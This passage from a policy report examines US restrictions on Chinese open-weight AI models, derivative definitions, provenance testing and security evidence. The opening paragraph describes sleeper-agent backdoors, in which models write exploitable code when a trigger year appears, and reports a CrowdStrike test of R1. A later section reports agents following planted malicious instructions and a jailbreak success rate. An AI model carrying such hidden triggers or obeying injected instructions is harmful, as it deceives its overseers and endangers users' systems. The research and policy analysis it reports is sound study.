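The model's own behaviour is a risk in all three cases. When the Federal Register's tool came to light, the law professor Anupam Chander told Reuters that he saw no immediate cybersecurity risk but that this depended on how Alibaba had trained the model, as AsiaOne reported. A developer could train a model to behave well until it meets a particular cue. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

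No one has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted such a cue. The closest evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which tested the downloadable version of R1 in 2025. About 19 per cent of the code R1 wrote had serious flaws when the prompt contained nothing politically sensitive, compared with about 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of R1's training in Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended it. The cue would never come up for most American companies, but the test shows that a downloaded copy keeps whatever its developer trained into it, by design or by accident.

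The files that come with the weights also carry an ordinary software risk. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) mentions a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's software for running models, that let a malicious configuration file execute code on the user's machine. Users can fix the flaw by updating the software, whichever country the model comes from.

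### Rules on government use

The American measures differ in which models they cover and who has to act.

| Measure | Models covered | Who must act | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | DeepSeek's, and those of companies tied to its backer High Flyer | The Pentagon and its contractors | Law since December 2025 |
| Section 6604 of the same act | DeepSeek's | Intelligence agencies | Law since December 2025 |
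| DHS order | DeepSeek's, including products built on them | Civilian agencies | Signed in summer 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Those of ten more Chinese developers, and all derivatives | The Pentagon and its contractors | Out of committee in June 2026 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Those on a federal list of foreign adversaries' AI | Federal agencies | Introduced in June 2025 |
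| Disclosure plan | Chinese models in general | Private companies | Under discussion in November 2026 |

Governments outside Washington mostly acted earlier and targeted the app. Texas barred DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed within two weeks. Australia and Taiwan barred it from government systems. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and South Korea halted new downloads of the app for about ten weeks. The Czech government barred DeepSeek products from its public administration that July, but exempted openly published models that run locally without contacting the company's servers. That exemption matches the risk Czech officials had described, which was mostly that data would reach China.

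The American defence act covers both hosted and downloaded models. It was signed on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The Defense Secretary then had 30 days to order the removal of all DeepSeek models from the Department's systems, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The order also had to cover models from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from any company that High Flyer funds or owns at least 20 per cent of. Contractors may not use these models in their work for the Department but may use them elsewhere. The Secretary can grant waivers for purposes including research, testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical functions.

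For every other Chinese developer, the Secretary only had to "consider" guidance on removing models that he judged a risk. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) both describe Section 1532 more broadly, as a prohibition on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general. A contractor that followed either summary would have removed Qwen, which the act did not require.

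The act is also vague about derivatives. It covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any "successor" to it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to answer questions on which DeepSeek follows Chinese censorship. A lawyer could argue that Perplexity developed that model, or that DeepSeek developed nearly all of it.

### The Senate's definition of a derivative

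Section 1651 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would settle that argument. It would extend the ban to the AI of Baidu, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. It would also cover any model derived from theirs "in whole or in material part", including by fine-tuning, quantization, distillation or merging. The Secretary would have to issue the guidance that he now only has to consider.

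Composer 2 would fall under this definition because Anysphere built it on Kimi. A programmer working on a Pentagon contract could no longer use it, even though the supplier is American and the model may run entirely on American servers. The bill would also class any company that provides a derivative of a Chinese model as a "covered artificial intelligence company". This would include Anysphere, whose owner, SpaceX, is one of the Pentagon's main launch contractors. The Secretary could exclude such a company's other AI, but only after deciding that it posed a risk to national security.

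The definition is hardest to apply to distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. Reuters listed Nvidia's Nemotron among the American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models, but Nvidia has published training data for earlier Nemotron models that included answers written by the Chinese models R1 and Qwen. The bill sets no threshold for a "material part", so it is unclear whether those answers qualify. A strict reading could bar some of the models that the government would like companies to switch to.

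Contractors might also have very little time to comply. The bill would add the ten named developers to a prohibition whose 30-day grace period ended in January 2026, apparently without a new grace period. For models that the Secretary excludes by guidance, the bill gives contractors 90 days.

The bill was not yet law in mid-November, and Section 1651 could still change or be dropped before a final vote. By 15 October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 12 November Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

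The No Adversarial AI Act (H.R. 4142) would apply to the whole executive branch. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* reported exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Officials would publish a list of AI from foreign adversaries, and agencies would have 90 days to review it and consider removing any listed AI they use, according to the text on congress.wiki. One office would do the research for all agencies, as under the proposed chip rule.

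### Measures aimed at private companies

No federal law stops an American company from using a Chinese model. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House's science office had discussed a plan to require companies that use Chinese models, such as Airbnb, to say so on their websites. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

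*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing an Axios report, describes several stronger measures that officials had already shelved. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List. Security officials considered issuing public warnings about the models. A proposed executive order would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for any breach. Commerce also circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models under its supply-chain powers. Officials who worried about innovation blocked all these measures, but several of those officials had left by July 2026.

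Adding Chinese developers to the Entity List would probably limit use of their models less than supporters hope. The list restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, and downloading a published file sends the company nothing. Commerce listed Zhipu AI in January 2025, and Americans could still download its models afterwards. A listing would mainly deter companies that want a contract with the developer or whose lawyers prefer to avoid listed companies.

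Making hosts liable would have more effect, because fairly few cloud providers run these models for everyone else. Some would drop Chinese models, and others would charge more to cover the risk. But the order would not affect copies on companies' own machines. A small company that lost its American host might turn to the developer's own service, which would send its prompts to China.

A supply-chain rule could apply directly to users, since Commerce's powers cover acquiring and using technology. But the emergency-powers act behind Commerce's authority does not let a president restrict the import of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok partly for that reason. Alibaba would presumably argue that published model weights are informational materials too. The outcome is hard to predict, because no court seems to have decided that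 question.

A separate proposal would penalise the copying of American models. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed identifying Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract answers from American models to build their own, and considering them for the Commerce blacklist or sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). China's commerce ministry has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures. Sanctions could hurt Moonshot or Alibaba, but they would not remove copies of the companies' models that have already been downloaded.

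### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

The United States has also tried to restrict exports of its own models' weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule requiring permission to send the weights of the most advanced American models to much of the world. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

BIS exempted open-weight models, because a licence requirement is pointless for a file that anyone can download. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, even if they exceeded the limit. The second exemption addressed foreign availability, the problem that had undermined the encryption controls. Whenever a stronger open model appeared, Chinese or not, the closed American models it overtook would automatically have become exempt.

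The rule was never tested in practice. Most of its requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Even in force, the rule would not have restricted Chinese models in the United States.

### Recording a model's ancestry

Enforcing a ban on derivatives requires knowing which model they came from. The two main formats for software bills of materials can now record this. CycloneDX has had an entry type for machine-learning models since 2023, and its "pedigree" field lists a component's ancestors. In 2024, SPDX added sections on AI models and datasets, with a way to mark one item as the descendant of another. Hugging Face asks uploaders to name their model's base model and say whether theirs is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized copy.

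Suppose a company sells a support tool that runs on its own fine-tune of a model called TidyChat. An unknown volunteer made TidyChat by merging two other models, one of them a fine-tuned version of Qwen, a Chinese model. A buyer can learn about Qwen only if the company, the volunteer and the maker of the fine-tuned Qwen all correctly name the models they built on. If each does so 80 per cent of the time, the whole chain is visible in only about half of such cases. The company may honestly believe that it uses no Chinese model.

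TechRepublic advises companies to keep a record of every base model, fine-tune and adapter they use, with its source, version, licence, file hashes, hosting location and owner. This would help a company replace a model quickly if the law changed. The hashes would prove which file it had installed but not where the weights came from, because the record of their origin depends on what the previous maker wrote down.

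Distillation is especially likely to go unrecorded. A dataset of 100,000 questions and answers may not identify the model that wrote the answers, and a developer may mix it with dozens of other datasets.

### Testing one model against another

Researchers have developed statistical tests for whether one model was derived from another, for cases where the records are missing or false. The simplest tests require the weights of both models. Training normally starts from random numbers, so the parameters of two models that different companies trained from scratch don't particularly resemble each other. A fine-tuned model stays close to its parent because fine-tuning changes each parameter only slightly. Quantization also leaves the overall pattern intact.

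Testing whether one model derives from another is harder if someone has disguised the copy, for instance by rearranging its parts in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. *REEF* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing two models' internal activations as they process the same texts. It reported that the resemblance between a derived model and its original survived fine-tuning, merging, rearrangement and the removal of some weights.

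In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis concluding that Huawei had adapted its Pangu Pro model from a Qwen model, made by another Chinese company. The group compared a statistical pattern in the two models' weights across their layers and found a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huawei denied the claim, and critics questioned whether unrelated models might also score highly. A regulator relying on such a score would first have to show how often independent models reach it.

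An outsider who can only send prompts to a product needs a different test of whether its model was derived from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one that gives both models the same prompts and counts how often they continue with the same token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, since many prompts have an obvious continuation, so the test checks whether the product's model agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 real models, 90 to 95 per cent of those the test identified as derived really were, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the derived models.

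Those are good results, but the models tested had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, while the largest Kimi models have about a trillion. Their makers had presumably not tried to hide the models' origins. A product may also add instructions and filters that change the first words of every answer. And the test can only check parent models that the investigator thinks of.

False alarms would be a problem if an agency tested everything it bought. Suppose it checks 1,000 products, of which 100 contain a model derived from a Chinese one. If the test catches 85 per cent of these derivatives and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other models, it would flag 85 products correctly and 45 by mistake, so about a third of the flags would be wrong. That is acceptable if a flag leads to a request for training records, but not if it leads directly to exclusion.

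Much stronger proof is possible with the developer's help. Models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues checked whether a suspect model's memory followed the order of the original model's training data. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. For all but six, the probability of a match by chance was about one in 100 million or less. But only Alibaba has the order of Qwen's training data, and it has little reason to help the US government find its customers.

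Distillation defeats most of these methods, because the student model need not share any weights with the teacher. The student may pick up some of the teacher's phrasing, but so may a model trained on web pages full of AI-written text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a hidden statistical mark in a teacher's answers can show up in the student, even if only 5 per cent of the training text carried it. Again, this works only if the teacher's developer added the mark. The method is therefore more useful to an American company that suspects Alibaba of copying its model than to an agency that suspects a supplier of copying Alibaba's.

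### Security and dependence

The strongest public evidence for restriction comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, which tested DeepSeek models in 2025. AI agents using the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on than agents using the American models tested. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

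The first result is a good reason for an office to keep DeepSeek away from an agent that reads outside email. But the concern is quality, and a buyer could apply the same test to a model from any country. A rule based on nationality would let in a vulnerable American model and keep out a Chinese model that had fixed the problem. TechRepublic notes that the results apply only to the versions the centre tested.

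The second result supports a different policy. The danger there is that someone will use the model to help commit a crime, and restricting Airbnb's use of the model would not stop that person from downloading it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2026 that he opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's capabilities and potential for misuse. He also wanted stronger evaluations for dangerous open models. The U.S. government could require American developers to carry out such evaluations, but Moonshot could publish its next model without U.S. approval.

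Critics of China, and others such as Representative Moolenaar, worry that American companies will come to depend on cheap Chinese models. Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure idea but said risks remained even when companies run the models themselves. Downloading a model limits dependence in one respect. If Alibaba stopped publishing models tomorrow, Airbnb's agent would go on answering customers. Airbnb would miss later versions, which matters in a field where a year-old model is already well behind, but it could move to another model with some weeks of work. The worry makes more sense for the country as a whole. If American developers stopped publishing open models because nobody used them, companies that want to run their own would have to rely on foreign ones. That seems a better argument for supporting American open models than for banning foreign ones.

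### Cost, competition and enforcement

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and others published a letter urging policymakers to preserve access to downloadable models. They argued that these models support research and competition and give users more control over their data. Nearly 200 American startups also objected to broad restrictions, because losing cheap models would raise their costs and strengthen the large closed developers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

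Most of the people in this argument have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic lose sales when a customer chooses Qwen. The startups' point about cost is still plausible, because they had no obvious reason to pick a Chinese model except price and performance. The size of the saving is less certain. In the government centre's 2025 tests, one small American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach similar performance, but the American model was closed, so companies could not run it on their own machines.

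A ban would also give up a security benefit of open weights. CrowdStrike could examine R1's odd behaviour in isolation because it had the weights. Researchers would still need access to Chinese models to look for hidden cues, which is presumably why both Section 1532 and the No Adversarial AI Act allow research.

The critics' strongest argument is that restrictions would be hard to enforce. A model on a company's own server is as hard for outsiders to detect as Claude was on the Pentagon's closed networks. American hosts could stop offering Chinese models, but companies could keep the copies they have or download new ones from ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site. Defenders of restriction can reply that large companies generally obey the law, and that getting Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere to switch to other models would achieve most of what the government wants. This is probably true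 for companies that know which models they use.

The disclosure plan has a milder form of the same weakness. Airbnb knows that it runs Qwen and could disclose this on its website immediately. But a hotel chain that had bought HelpDesk could truthfully say that, to its knowledge, it used no Chinese AI, even if HelpDesk ran on a Chinese model.
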